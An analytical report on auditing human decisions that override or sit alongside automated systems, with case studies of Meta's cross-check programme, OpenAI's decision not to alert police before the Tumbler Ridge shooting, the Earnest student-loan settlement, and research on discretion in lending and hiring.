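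Meta has made progress on auditing the lists, but the work is incomplete. In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marked the recommendation on list audits as complete. Software now sends some listed entities for re-evaluation before their enrolment expires, and flags those that often break the rules so that staff can consider removing them. Other categories still get a partly manual review. The Board had wanted data on how many entities these audits removed and why, but the appendix does not include it.

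Meta also marked as complete the recommendation to use trends in overturn rates. It has built an internal dashboard that shows them alongside other measures, but it refuses to base enforcement on past rates alone. It had argued in its reply to the Board that doing so could create a presumption of guilt before anyone looked at the post. This is a good objection to treating a post more harshly because of its language, but a weaker one to using the rates to decide where to send more reviewers.

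The appendix listed eight recommendations as still open. Meta had not published clear criteria for the lists or finished work on requiring more than one employee to approve an addition. It had started a review of the government and civic list, using specialists separate from the teams that usually choose its members. Meta had retreated from a 2023 promise to partly separate users it protects for human rights reasons from those it protects for business reasons. By the end of 2025, it was only "assessing feasibility".

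The public still had no regular figures on cross-check's errors. Meta reported that its systems could now produce many of the metrics the Board wanted, including data on wrongful removals. Meta was checking these metrics and expected to update the Board in the second half of 2026 on how it would publish them.

Meta's overall totals make its response look more complete than this. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counted 326 recommendations on all subjects that Meta had answered by the end of 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company had committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it could do so. That 80% still includes commitments that Meta has downgraded from "in part" to "assessing feasibility".

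The most promising change may be one that users can benefit from without being on a list. According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the cross-check teams asked the Board in March 2025 how to cover more users. The company then invested more in Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case to several reviewers and follows the majority, while its most specialised reviewers continued to review sensitive posts about activism and journalism. A majority vote has no built-in preference for leaving a post up. If three independent reviewers each misjudge one post in ten, the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time, whether the post is harmless or not.

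### People and AI since January 2025

Meta has also changed how posts reach its reviewers. In January 2025 it announced that its automated systems would stop scanning for less severe violations and look only for content such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said earlier efforts had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship". But the company gave no examples of overreach and no data on error rates, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). The Board had found a similar gap in cross-check.

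By the end of 2025 Meta was describing a "company-wide shift away from automated detection in favor of user reports". Software still searches for the most serious content, but Meta relies more on users to report the rest. Human reviewers still make the difficult decisions, and the most specialised reviewers handle the most sensitive posts.

Less scanning should mean fewer wrongful removals for cross-check to prevent, but also more rule-breaking posts that nobody flags, which cross-check cannot address. Greater reliance on user reports makes organised false reporting a bigger danger, particularly for dissidents and journalists who are not on a list.

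Meta has launched a first version of a system for measuring "enforcement precision and reviewer effectiveness". Precision usually means the share of removals that were correct. If Meta uses the word that way, the figure will help show whether Meta is removing too much, but an auditor would also need a sample of unflagged posts to find out what Meta is missing.

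## OpenAI's decision not to alert police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI has reviewers who read private ChatGPT conversations and sometimes have to consider whether to call the police. In June 2025 the company considered reporting Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. It banned her account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself.

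### The account in June 2025

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police (O'Leary, 2026). The company banned the account for breaking the rules but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

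The Wall Street Journal had already reported a disagreement inside the company. The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, says that about a dozen employees discussed the conversations and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. Managers decided against it. The Next Web (2026) reports that the employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", while leaders applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold".

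OpenAI has confirmed that it considered alerting the authorities. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company contacted the RCMP, Canada's national police, only after the shooting. Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used ChatGPT through a second account despite its ban, and it gave the details to the police. The company's system for detecting banned users who return had failed to detect her.

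Families and survivors have since sued. They say that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the RCMP. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty complaints filed on 2 September add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. One complaint says that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it. The claim is made "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it first-hand.

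Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision or that the investigators report to him. They report to Kwon, as does the legal department. Kwon also denied that political or public-relations factors influenced the decision.

| | OpenAI's statements | Press reports | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did staff recommend calling the police? | The company considered a referral | Some of about a dozen employees urged it | The investigations team recommended it |
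| Who decided against it? | Not Lehane | Company leaders | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
| Why? | No "credible and imminent planning" | Leaders applied a "higher threshold" | Concern for the company's image |

It is still unclear whether the managers settled a split among their staff, with only four of the dozen employees wanting to call the police, or rejected a formal recommendation from the investigations team, whose job was to assess threats. Rejecting a formal recommendation would need a much better explanation. Kwon's denial also leaves open who did make the decision.

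### The threshold and how it changed

OpenAI has described the 2025 threshold in two ways. A spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", whereas O'Leary's letter refers to "planning". A user can pose a risk without revealing a plan, so the second version is harder to meet. If managers were looking for a plan and their staff were looking for a risk, they could have disagreed even after reading the same conversations carefully.

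Both versions of the rule require the danger to be imminent, and the attack came eight months later. The managers may have applied the rule correctly. If so, the fault was in the rule, which left out serious but more distant threats. It's also possible that an attack was imminent in June and the shooter put it off.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for alerting police. According to the letter, they now cover users who may pose a risk of imminent violence even if they do not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the June account to police if the company discovered it today.

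In the letter, written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary says that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least some of the loosening probably came before the attack. If the new criteria already covered the banned account, OpenAI could have gone back to it and called the RCMP in time. The letter does not mention any re-examination of cases that staff had closed under the old rule. An organisation that lowers a threshold should search its recent refusals for cases that would now meet it, which a good decision log would make quick.

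Changing the criteria also does not settle who has the final say. If The Next Web's account is right, some staff thought the risk was imminent under the old criteria, and their leaders disagreed. Staff and leaders could disagree in the same way under the new criteria.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the company's current review process. Software flags a conversation or an account. A trained reviewer reads the material in context and can dismiss it, find a violation or escalate it. In a few cases, the company then investigates further, using "structured criteria" to assess the risk, and it notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI does not publish these criteria. It also does not identify who makes the final decision, whereas Meta disclosed that its global leadership could decide cross-check cases.

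Users can appeal the loss of an account, but nobody can appeal a decision not to call the police, because the people in danger don't know that anyone made one. A mistaken decision not to call therefore usually stays hidden unless somebody gets hurt.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor reconstructing the June decision would want a log with the software's flag, the date of each step, and each reviewer's opinion, preferably recorded before the group discussed the case. If opinions were recorded only afterwards, a junior employee who wanted to call the police might already have deferred to a manager who disagreed, and the log would show a consensus. The log should also list everyone who took part in the final decision and their departments, which would help a great deal in resolving the dispute over Lehane.

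The log should include the exact wording of the criterion and which part the case failed. "Did not meet threshold" is too vague, because a threat can fail because it looks like fiction or because it looks real but not imminent. In the second case, it would make sense to keep the file open and review it in a month.

The auditor would also need to see how OpenAI treated similar cases. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, the Journal reported that the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, that some staff wanted to alert the authorities more often, and that the legal team argued for users' privacy. An auditor could take every case that reached senior managers in 2025 and compare those they referred with those they did not. If managers had turned down 40 of 60 recommendations to refer, the June decision would look routine and the policy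 would need scrutiny. If they had turned down only two, the auditor would want to know how those two differed from the rest.

The comparison should also cover different countries. In February O'Leary promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, which suggests that OpenAI did not have them in 2025. An equally alarming user in Ohio may therefore have been easier to report.

### Why the outcome is a poor guide

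*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what the decider could have known at the time. It is hard to resist in a case like this. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that Altman wrote to the town in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient". But neither the apology nor the deaths show whether the managers misjudged the evidence they had in June.

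Suppose 5,000 users a year write things about as alarming as the June conversations, and one in 1,000 of them later attacks someone. If OpenAI reports none of them, its decisions will seem right 4,995 times and terribly wrong five times. But its reviewers had the same grounds for concern every time, so if it was wrong not to report the five, it was also wrong not to report the rest.

Outcome bias can also protect a company. A manager who dismisses a detailed, believable threat has made a bad decision even if the user never carries it out, but in that case there will be no lawsuit and probably no inquiry. An auditor who looks only at cases that ended in violence will miss most of these decisions.

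O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account has the same weakness, since she made it knowing what the user had done. This case is now too well known to test her claim by blind re-review. Mother Jones has published the contents of the conversations, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, and many reviewers would recognise them. A better test would use equally serious but obscure cases from the same period, with the names, dates and original decisions removed.

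It is also uncertain what a referral would have achieved. British Columbia argues in its own lawsuit that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". OpenAI's information might have prompted the police to visit the shooter, or they might have filed it and done nothing more.

### What it costs to report more people

OpenAI now reports far more people to police. In a post of 30 October 2026, it disclosed "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace it would make more than 800 referrals a year, at least about 27 times the Journal's figure of 15 to 30, if both figures count the same thing.

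A looser rule catches more dangerous people and many more harmless ones, because very few people who write about violence commit any. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 flagged accounts a year and 10 of those users will attack someone. The referral numbers in the table below roughly match OpenAI's old and new rates, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Users referred to police | 20 | 800 |
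| Future attackers referred | 2 | 7 |
| Harmless users referred | 18 | 793 |
| Future attackers missed | 8 | 3 |

Under the loose rule, OpenAI identifies five more attackers and gives police the names of 775 more harmless people, or 155 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that if the police only made a phone call, but it is harder to accept if armed officers turn up at the home of somebody in a mental health crisis. Police also have limited time, and if nearly all of OpenAI's reports turn out to be about harmless people, they may take the next one less seriously.

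Reporting a user to the police reduces their privacy even if the police do nothing, because a stranger has read the conversation and passed it on. OpenAI acknowledges that people discuss violence with ChatGPT for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons. Some are frightened by their own thoughts and may stop telling anyone about them if they expect a visit from the police. They may even stop telling ChatGPT, which OpenAI trains to direct people in distress towards help.

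OpenAI offered two news stories as evidence that referrals work, and one of them also shows how much is at stake for the person reported. Rijo describes the arrest of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies.

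The referral may well have saved a child's life. But the lawyer's objection is serious if accurate, because a remark can look very different beside the reply that prompted it. An auditor should check what OpenAI sends to the police as well as whom it reports. Judging by the dates, the arrest happened around 20 June, before the third quarter began, so this case is not one of the 200.

### 200 referrals out of how many?

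OpenAI's post does not break down its referral figure by country, type of threat or result, and it gives no total for any earlier quarter. It also omits the numbers an outsider would need to assess the people making these decisions: how many accounts the software flagged, how many of those a person reviewed, how many referrals staff recommended, and how many of those recommendations managers declined.

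The number of referrals OpenAI reports doesn't show how often managers overrule their investigators. If staff recommended 210 referrals and managers nearly always agreed, declining only 10, OpenAI would report 200. It would also report 200 if staff recommended 2,000 and managers declined 1,800. Managers would then be rejecting nine recommendations in ten, and rejecting one, as the plaintiffs say they did in June 2025, would be normal practice.

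The number reviewed matters because a dangerous conversation cannot lead to a referral if nobody reads it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. If a large share of flagged accounts wait unread, loosening the referral criteria will help less than hiring more reviewers.

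The rise in referrals is also hard to interpret without these totals. The looser criteria probably explain much of it, but ChatGPT may have more users, or its software may flag more conversations.

OpenAI already publishes better figures about government requests for user data than about its own referrals to police. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 requests for the content of users' conversations or files and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. Readers can work out how often OpenAI disclosed data, although not whether it was right to. For its own referrals, OpenAI publishes only how many it made, without the number of cases it considered.

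The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months after that. It says the report will contain "relevant data" but has not committed to any particular measure. Besides the four totals, it would help to know how often police told OpenAI that they had found no threat. Police may not always reply, but without some feedback, reviewers cannot learn which of their referrals were mistakes.

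### The lawsuits and the duty to report

OpenAI faces 37 claims from victims, families and witnesses, seven filed in April and the rest in September. British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September, also in federal court in San Francisco. According to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026), the suit accuses the company of negligence and alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that leaders refused. No court had tested any of the allegations at that point. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby has also accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation.

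In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because many witnesses and records are there and the case involves the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. This argument is reasonable for questions about what the police knew and might have done. But the people who decided not to call the police worked for a company based in California, and British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, gave the location of that decision as the reason for suing in the United States. Unless OpenAI publishes its internal records, a court order is probably the best chance of finding out who recommended what.

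After the shooting, Canadian officials summoned OpenAI's safety team and warned that they would regulate if the company did not change. In the letter that followed, O'Leary promised to keep strengthening the referral criteria and to be transparent about reports to the police. It is unclear whether Canada has since made such reporting a legal duty. In September Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, was still criticising governments for letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

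A legal duty would leave company managers with less choice, but someone would still have to decide which conversations met the legal test. The penalties would matter as much as the test. If a company could be fined for missing a threat but never for reporting a harmless person, it would have good reason to report almost everyone its software flagged.

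## Earnest: underwriters who overrode a student-loan model

Lenders can check some of their employees' judgments by seeing whether borrowers repay or default. To do this, a lender must know which loans its employees approved against the model's recommendation. Earnest Operations, a US company that makes and refinances student loans, allegedly had no practice of recording those decisions.

In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, about its models and its underwriters. Earnest denies the allegations and said it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation, so no court ruled on them. Most of the detail comes from the settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which sets out her office's side at length and Earnest's in one paragraph.

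### Three automated stages and a human one

Earnest's software generally assessed applicants in three stages, called "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The first two included "knockout rules", which set minimum requirements for getting a loan. Until June 2023, one set of these rules rejected anyone without at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residents. Earnest applied this set before people had submitted a full application, so it did not consider whether those it rejected could repay. An audit of underwriters' overrides would probably miss these people, because their applications ended before an underwriter had anything to override.

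A model scored the remaining applicants to recommend whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Earnest's written policy allowed exceptions only if a senior credit officer or a credit committee approved them. But according to the settlement, underwriters could in practice override the model on both approvals and interest rates until 2018.

Earnest had no written policy on making exceptions. It gave underwriters a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to balance them, so two underwriters could follow the list and reach opposite decisions. The attorney general alleged that some applicants with similar finances did get different outcomes. A single manual adjustment could move someone across the approval threshold. In internal chats, staff worried that colleagues were misapplying these adjustments and discussed individual underwriters' biases.

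Some of the discretion was based on a theory that certain degrees and jobs predicted a high future income. An underwriter could give a discount to someone at a top law firm even if the model's score implied a higher rate. Earnest could have put the applicant's employer into the model and tested whether it predicted repayment, so this was not private information.

The settlement does not give the number of overrides or compare them by race. The measured racial disparity it alleges concerns a variable in one of the models. It is therefore unclear whether the underwriters widened racial gaps, narrowed them or made little difference.

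### How lenders normally track overrides

Lenders that use credit scores usually count overrides separately by direction. A *low-side override* approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and a *high-side override* refuses one who scored above it. The lender calculates each rate by dividing the number of overrides by the number of applicants on that side of the cut-off. It also records the reason for each override and who approved it, and compares the rates across branches, underwriters and groups of applicants.

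Low-side overrides are easier to check than high-side ones because they lead to loans, so auditors can compare actual defaults with the model's predictions. Suppose underwriters approve 200 applicants to whom the model gave a 14% chance of default on average. If 16 of them default instead of the expected 28, then probably either the underwriters knew something the model didn't account for, or the model overestimated the risk for everyone in that range of scores. Comparing these loans with others at similar scores would help show which explanation is right.

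Auditors need to record prices separately from approvals. Suppose the model offers a 5% rate to 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and underwriters cut the rate by half a percentage point for 40 people in A and 10 in B. All 200 get loans, so approval rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1.00. But the average interest rate is 4.80% in A and 4.95% in B. On a balance of $60,000, each discount saves the borrower about $300 in interest in the first year.

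A lender can also limit where staff have discretion. German banks often use a traffic-light system, according to *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study by the Berlin research institute HIIG. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. This makes the analysts' work easier to audit because the colour shows which files they decided. But staff may also handle other files manually. One adviser asked about a mortgage for parents on parental leave, and a caseworker said they should "just process it manually". An auditor who looked only at yellow cases would miss that decision.

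### A menu without the real reasons

US law requires a lender that refuses an application to send the applicant a notice with specific reasons. When Earnest's employees refused someone manually, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu in the company's database. Earnest's models used facts about an applicant's education, including the type of degree, the school's rank and the default rate among its former students. Various versions of the menu omitted one or more of these facts.

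The attorney general alleged that when an employee's real reason was missing from the menu, the employee would choose another one. An applicant who lost points because of their school might therefore receive a letter citing something else, such as their income. They could spend a year trying to earn more before applying again, and would have no reason to question the use of their school's default rate.

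Wrong reasons also mislead auditors. Suppose a lender refuses 300 people, 100 because of their schools, 100 because of their incomes and 100 because of their credit histories. The menu has no option for schools, so staff record 60 of the school refusals as income and 40 as credit history. The log shows 160 refusals for income, 140 for credit history and none for schools. An auditor would conclude that the lender was strict about income and would have no reason to examine its treatment of schools. Blank fields would have been better, because the auditor could see that reasons were missing.

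Facebook's news curators also had to choose from a fixed list of reasons when they excluded a topic, so even a complete log can have the same weakness. Adding an "other" option with space for an explanation helps, especially if someone regularly reads the explanations and updates the list. An auditor can also sample some refusals, use the model to find which facts lowered each score the most, and compare those facts with the reasons in the letters.

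Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons for refusals automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. The application then went to an employee, who had to work out why the lending model had refused it but could not see how that model had reached its result. At best, the employee could make an informed guess, which the applicant would have received as the explanation for the model's decision.

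### How old judgments became software

Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard. Staff selected the variables and weights they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, one variable was the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average default rate among a school's former students. An applicant could lose points because other people from the same school had failed to repay. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

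In 2019 Earnest also began making new loans to students. According to the settlement, it designed the model for these loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. The attorney general called those decisions arbitrary and unfair, citing both the underwriters' discretion and the default-rate variable. If the allegation is right, underwriters' judgments from before 2018 could still affect applicants after the company stopped letting underwriters override the model.

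A lending model's designers choose what it learns to predict from past cases. If they choose repayment, it learns which facts distinguish people who repaid from people who did not. Choosing approval instead treats the lender's past decisions as correct, because the model learns which facts distinguish the people the lender accepted from those it refused.

Suppose underwriters approved 90% of borderline applicants who worked at top law firms and 40% of other borderline applicants, although both groups would have repaid equally often. A model trained to predict approval would estimate a 90% chance of approval for the first group and 40% for the second. If the lender then approves everyone with an estimated chance above 50%, it accepts all the borderline applicants from top law firms and none of the others. The gap in approval rates grows from 50 percentage points to 100 because the cutoff eliminates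 the exceptions the underwriters made in both groups.

The bias also becomes harder to find, because underwriters who share the old preference will agree with the new model and seldom override it. The low override rate will look reassuring even though the model is biased. An auditor has to ask what the model learned to predict and who made the decisions it learned from. The British medical school in Zuiderveen Borgesius's example made the same mistake, with a program that learned from biased admission decisions.

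Lenders still have practical reasons to train models to copy their staff's decisions. *Managers versus Machines* (2022), which used machine learning to replicate loan officers' behaviour, explains that defaults in commercial lending are extremely rare and that a bank may have goals besides avoiding them. A new product also has no repayment history. But a lender should first find out how its staff made their decisions. In *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (2026), Hu, Huang and colleagues found that evaluators on a microlending platform favoured women partly because they preferred them and partly because they believed women were more creditworthy. A lender can test that belief against repayment data, but a model trained on the evaluators' approvals would reproduce the effects of both the preference and the belief without distinguishing them.

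Training on repayment does not remove the problem entirely, because of selective labels. If underwriters rarely approved graduates of certain schools, the model is trained on few examples of those graduates repaying.

### What Earnest must now record

The settlement imposes duties for both kinds of decision, but it is much more specific about the models.

| | Model decisions | Underwriters' decisions |
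|---|---|---|
| Contents of the record | Inputs, prediction, how Earnest used the prediction, approval or refusal, price, and any later missed payments | Documentation of every decision, with no list of what it must contain |
| Testing | Fair-lending tests every year and after events such as a model update | Assessment and monitoring every year |
| Safeguards | Retraining or changing models to comply with the law | Legal training, and controls on overrides of scores and prices |
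| Minimum retention of documents | Four years | Four years |
| Staff concerns | A way to report algorithmic bias without repercussions | No equivalent |

Earnest could find many overrides from the model records alone, by comparing each prediction with the final decision and price, but it might not know who made each override or why. A note such as "Approved on judgment" might satisfy a duty to document the decision, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from it. Four years may also be too short a time to keep the underwriter's explanation, since student loans often run for ten years or more. A borrower could default after Earnest had discarded the explanation for approving the loan.

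The settlement requires a protected way for employees to report a model they suspect of bias, but not a colleague. This is an odd gap, given that the attorney general's evidence included chats in which staff worried about underwriters' adjustments.

The definition of human underwriting leaves another gap because it excludes reviews done solely to check identity, income or documents, or to prevent fraud. The annual monitoring of underwriters would not have to cover those reviews, although staff can treat groups unequally in them by checking one group's payslips more often than another's.

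The settlement addresses some of the ways old decisions could persist. Earnest may not use the school's rank or default rate in any model, and it may not build a model that replicates the green-card rule. The settlement has no similar clause against a model that copies the underwriters' past decisions. But Earnest must keep an inventory of the data it uses to train each model, which should let an inspector notice if it trains a model on those decisions again. It must also have methods for checking that every reason in every refusal letter is accurate.

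Other lenders may pay less attention to the settlement's duties for underwriters. *No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025), a law firm's article, recommends the settlement's governance framework as a model for companies that use AI in lending. Its list of the framework's key elements includes policies, testing, inventories and explanations for models, but omits the requirements for human overrides.

### When discretion improves lending

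This doesn't mean Earnest would have done better to forbid overrides from the start. Some of the best evidence for discretion comes from suppliers that lend to business customers by letting them pay after delivery. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 of these suppliers on Credit2B, a platform that uses a neural network to give each customer a risk score and a recommended credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave half of the suppliers, chosen at random, a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, with instructions to use it to add their "expertise and private information".

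The suppliers with the slider deviated from the model's recommendations by 18% more than the others did. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and did not lend more overall. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among their customers than among the other suppliers' customers. A payment counted as late once it passed its due date, which is much milder than a default on a student loan.

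Future orders also rose by 68% more for suppliers with the slider. That effect is surprisingly large for a group that did not increase its total lending, and it deserves more caution than the result on late payments. The journal version, *Machine plus man* (2020), also reports larger falls in credit risk and larger increases in orders.

Discretion improved payments mainly among private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. Suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it when the customer was a public company or a private one with social media accounts, and they did worse with customers that many suppliers were competing for. They may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales, which would be a mistake by the standard of a model trained only to predict late payment.

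The experiment tested whether making discretion easier improved results, and it lasted only two months. It did not compare people with a machine acting alone, because suppliers in both groups could depart from the recommendations to some extent, and many already did before the slider was introduced. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board.

Although the experiment was about human discretion, the Credit2B platform did not save the adjustments people made with the slider. Costello and colleagues had to infer them by comparing the recommended limits with the amounts customers owed.

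*Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, questions whether suppliers were using private information. The extra departures from the model were concentrated on newer customers, although suppliers should know more about older ones. It suggests that the slider may have worked partly by drawing attention to the credit limit. Suppliers had told Costello and colleagues that they investigate new customers especially carefully, and the researchers argued that the model has less payment history for those customers. Both explanations are plausible. If the discussion is right, a prompt to look again might achieve much of the benefit without giving staff wider powers.

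*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a second field experiment, which tested what helps people override an algorithm well. The experiment varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind a highly accurate algorithm's recommendations. Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that showing these factors did not substantially increase the number of disagreements, but made them more selective and effective. Evaluators were better at noticing when the factors seemed to contradict one another, and overriding was most likely to help in those cases.

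The collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted. The benefit came from a fairly small number of cases, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. The study also found that disagreements did not improve the results when they arose only because evaluators weighed cases differently from the algorithm. This finding counts against Earnest's law-firm discounts, which seem to have come from a different theory about the same facts rather than a sign that the model had made an error.

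Lu and Zhang report a related result in *1 + 1 > 2?*, based on a field experiment at an Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations, and the combination reduced gender bias.

The strongest evidence against discretion comes from car loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) analysed 140,000 applications that a lender had randomly assigned to human or algorithmic underwriting. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The later journal version adds that people and the algorithm performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones.

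This seems to conflict with the Credit2B result, since people helped with the difficult cases there and did badly with them here. One likely explanation is that the suppliers dealt with their customers regularly and could learn things that weren't available to the model. A car-loan underwriter may have little beyond the application, and a complicated application is easier to misjudge.

The gap in car lending was also larger around thresholds where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found a similar pattern at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more to the profit from the AI system's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, meaning knowledge that is hard to express as data. They added less profit when their own interests conflicted with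 the company's.

So an auditor should look for overrides where staff plausibly had information the model lacked, and be suspicious of overrides that rely on facts the model already had. Earnest's underwriters could have been making either kind, and the company could not easily tell which without a record of their reasons.

### US fair-lending law in late 2026

The main federal law against discrimination in credit is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA). For decades, Regulation B, which implements the act, recognised an "effects test". Under that test, a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*, and they call intentional unequal treatment *disparate treatment*.

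On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from Regulation B. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* states the agency's view that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. By the time the change took effect on 21 July, the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact to supervise lenders and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

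Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, DC, in May. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

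Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warned in April. The Fair Housing Act matters for mortgages but gives little help to someone refinancing a student loan, so state law has become more important for companies like Earnest. States are moving in the opposite direction from Washington, and lenders are resisting. California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen fair-lending enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

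The federal change would affect some of the Earnest allegations more than others. The attorney general's claim about the school default rate relied partly on disparate impact under ECOA, although she also called the practice unfair under Massachusetts consumer law. Her claim about the underwriters' unrecorded discretion relied only on the state law. ECOA itself requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, so a menu that produces false reasons would still be a problem under federal law.

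Human overrides also remain a federal concern, because ECOA still forbids underwriters from treating similar applicants differently because of race. A regulator that looks for direct evidence of intent may find it only if staff put their prejudices in writing, but comparing overrides across groups can reveal a suspicious pattern even without written evidence. Such comparisons will be harder for outsiders in small-business lending, because on 1 May 2026 the bureau removed prices and reasons for refusal from the data it requires lenders to report.

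## Hiring managers who overruled a job test

Employers can check some hiring decisions much as lenders check loans, because they learn how long each new worker stays. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) used length of employment to assess managers who could overrule a job test. Workers left sooner if they were hired by managers who seemed to overrule the test more often.

A company that sells job tests supplied the data on condition of anonymity, so the paper doesn't name the 15 firms that used its test or the exact job. The job was low-skilled service work similar to data entry, marking standardised tests or answering calls. People worked alone on one main task. The median worker left after 99 days, although the firms paid for training that could last several weeks.

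Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes on an online questionnaire about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm compared their answers with those of past workers and rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow (moderate) and 20% red (low). Human resources managers saw the colour along with the résumé and interview. The firms encouraged managers to use the rating but left them a lot of freedom to overrule it.

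The colours predicted how long workers stayed. Among those who had already left, workers rated green had stayed 122 days on average, those rated yellow 110 and those rated red 92.

### Tenure after testing began

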